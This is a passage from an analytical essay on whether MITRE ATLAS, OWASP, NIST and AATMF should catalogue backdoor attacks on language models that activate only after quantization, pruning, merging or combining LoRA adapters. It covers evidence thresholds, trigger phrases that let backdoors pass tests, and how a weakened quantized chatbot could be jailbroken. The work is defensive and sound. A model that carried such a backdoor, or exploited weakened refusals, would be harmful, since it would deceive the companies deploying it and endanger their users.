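MITRE's strictest published rule applies to ATT&CK, its older framework. MITRE's *Contribute* page limits ATT&CK to behaviour that real intruders have used, which excludes hypothetical techniques, "lab-only proofs of concept" and methods that only red teams have tried. MITRE also won't create an entry for something that an existing technique covers, although it often uses such submissions to improve the existing text.

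ATT&CK's rules would exclude every attack in the table for lack of a real case. ATLAS also accepts techniques that have worked only in research, which it grades Feasible. Manipulation of the hardware supply chain has that grade in release 2026.07. Most of the attacks in the table would qualify too, but poisoned calibration data might not yet.

ATT&CK's rule against duplicates would be the bigger obstacle if ATLAS applied it, because Manipulate AI Model already covers these attacks in general terms. Cunningham and Dotter describe a new process that makes it easier for outsiders to propose ATLAS techniques, but give no criteria for accepting one. MITRE's treatment of chat templates is a more useful guide. A malicious template arguably fitted the old definition of Manipulate AI Model, but MITRE gave templates their own sub-technique in July 2026.

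OWASP uses votes and incident data to rank ten broad risks. An attack of this kind would more likely enter the list as an example within the supply-chain entry, which is much easier than becoming a ranked risk. The 2025 edition already includes attacks through shared merges among its examples, though none of its references documents one, so OWASP evidently didn't require a known victim.

OWASP also accepts that a short incident record can be misleading. According to Invicti, the incident data alone would have removed prompt injection from the 2026 top ten. OWASP kept it in first place, partly on the grounds that successful defences leave fewer incidents to record. That explanation probably doesn't apply to merge-activated attacks, since few companies are likely to test for them. They could instead go unrecorded because the victim may never find out which file caused the harm.

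NIST AI 100-2 describes the quantization-activated attack based on laboratory evidence from one research paper, with no reported victim. By that standard, a future edition could also describe the attacks that work through pruning, merging and pairs of adapters. Giving them a number would be a further step, but NIST's existing criteria are enough to classify most of them.

### What a named entry would add

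The main benefit would be a specific instruction to test the copy the company will run and compare it with the model or models it came from. If the company suspects the calibration data, it can compress the model again using text it trusts and compare the two results.

Adapters take more work because serving software can load them in different combinations. A company with three adapters has seven possible combinations:

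2³ − 1 = 7

Three adapters, used alone or together, give 14 cases to test if the base model runs at both 16 and 4 bits. Ten adapters would give 1,023 combinations at each precision, so it would be easier to restrict which adapters the software can load together.

At least one other classification gives this kind of advice. AATMF, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers the *LoRATK* method of merging one backdoored adapter into many useful ones in entry T13-AT-007. The entry recommends testing merged adapters for safety before deployment, recording each adapter's source, checking for unusual weights, and "composition testing", which means trying adapters together to see whether new behaviour emerges.

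AATMF's entry doesn't name colluding adapters, because the *LoRATK* backdoor it covers works before the merge and survives it. A reader who followed the entry's advice could still catch them, since it recommends composition testing, the check that *Colluding LoRA* calls for. An entry can therefore help against an attack it doesn't name if the test it recommends is specific enough.

An entry naming these attacks would need to include a warning that some of them, including Liu and Yan's, also require a trigger phrase, so passing a test is weak evidence that the deployed copy is safe.

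A named entry would also improve the incident record. About 14% of the incidents that OWASP collected for its 2026 edition lacked enough detail to classify. Even in a detailed report, an analyst could obscure one of these attacks by recording only "model poisoning" and omitting that the original model behaved well. Without a label for the attack, investigators have less reason to compare the original with the deployed copy, and the lack of recorded cases can then be used to argue against creating the label.

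One shared entry would provide most of these benefits without adding twenty variants. In ATLAS, it could be a sub-technique of Manipulate AI Model that covers components an attacker prepares to become harmful after compression or combination. OWASP could add an example to its supply-chain entry, and NIST could give the attack a number and link it to the existing paragraph. The shared entry would include quantization, pruning, merging and colluding adapters as examples. The frameworks could wait for direct evidence before adding poisoned calibration data, although they could include it in their definitions of data poisoning with only a few more words.

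### Safety loss without an attacker

Ordinary compression or merging can accidentally make a model less safe. This loss doesn't belong in AI 100-2 or ATLAS, because both classify what adversaries do. If analysts logged every quantized model with weaker refusals as a poisoned model, they would count many attacks that never happened.

A warning that compression or merging can weaken refusals would fit more easily in OWASP's list, which covers risks in general. The 2025 edition has an entry on misinformation, which can arise without an attacker, and it includes unclear licences and outdated models among its supply-chain risks.

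A company that finds its compressed model answering dangerous requests may not know at first whether the cause is an accident or an attack. The same comparison with the original model can detect both, and the company should keep the compressed model out of use in either case. After an accident, it can try a different quantizer or a higher precision, but after an attack it should also stop using other files from the same source and warn the site that hosts them.

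An attacker can also deliberately exploit a weakness that quantization introduced by accident. Suppose someone notices that a company's 4-bit chatbot refuses fewer dangerous requests than the original model, and starts sending it requests that the original would have refused. Nobody tampered with the weights, but ATLAS would classify this as a jailbreak, and NIST would classify it as misuse.
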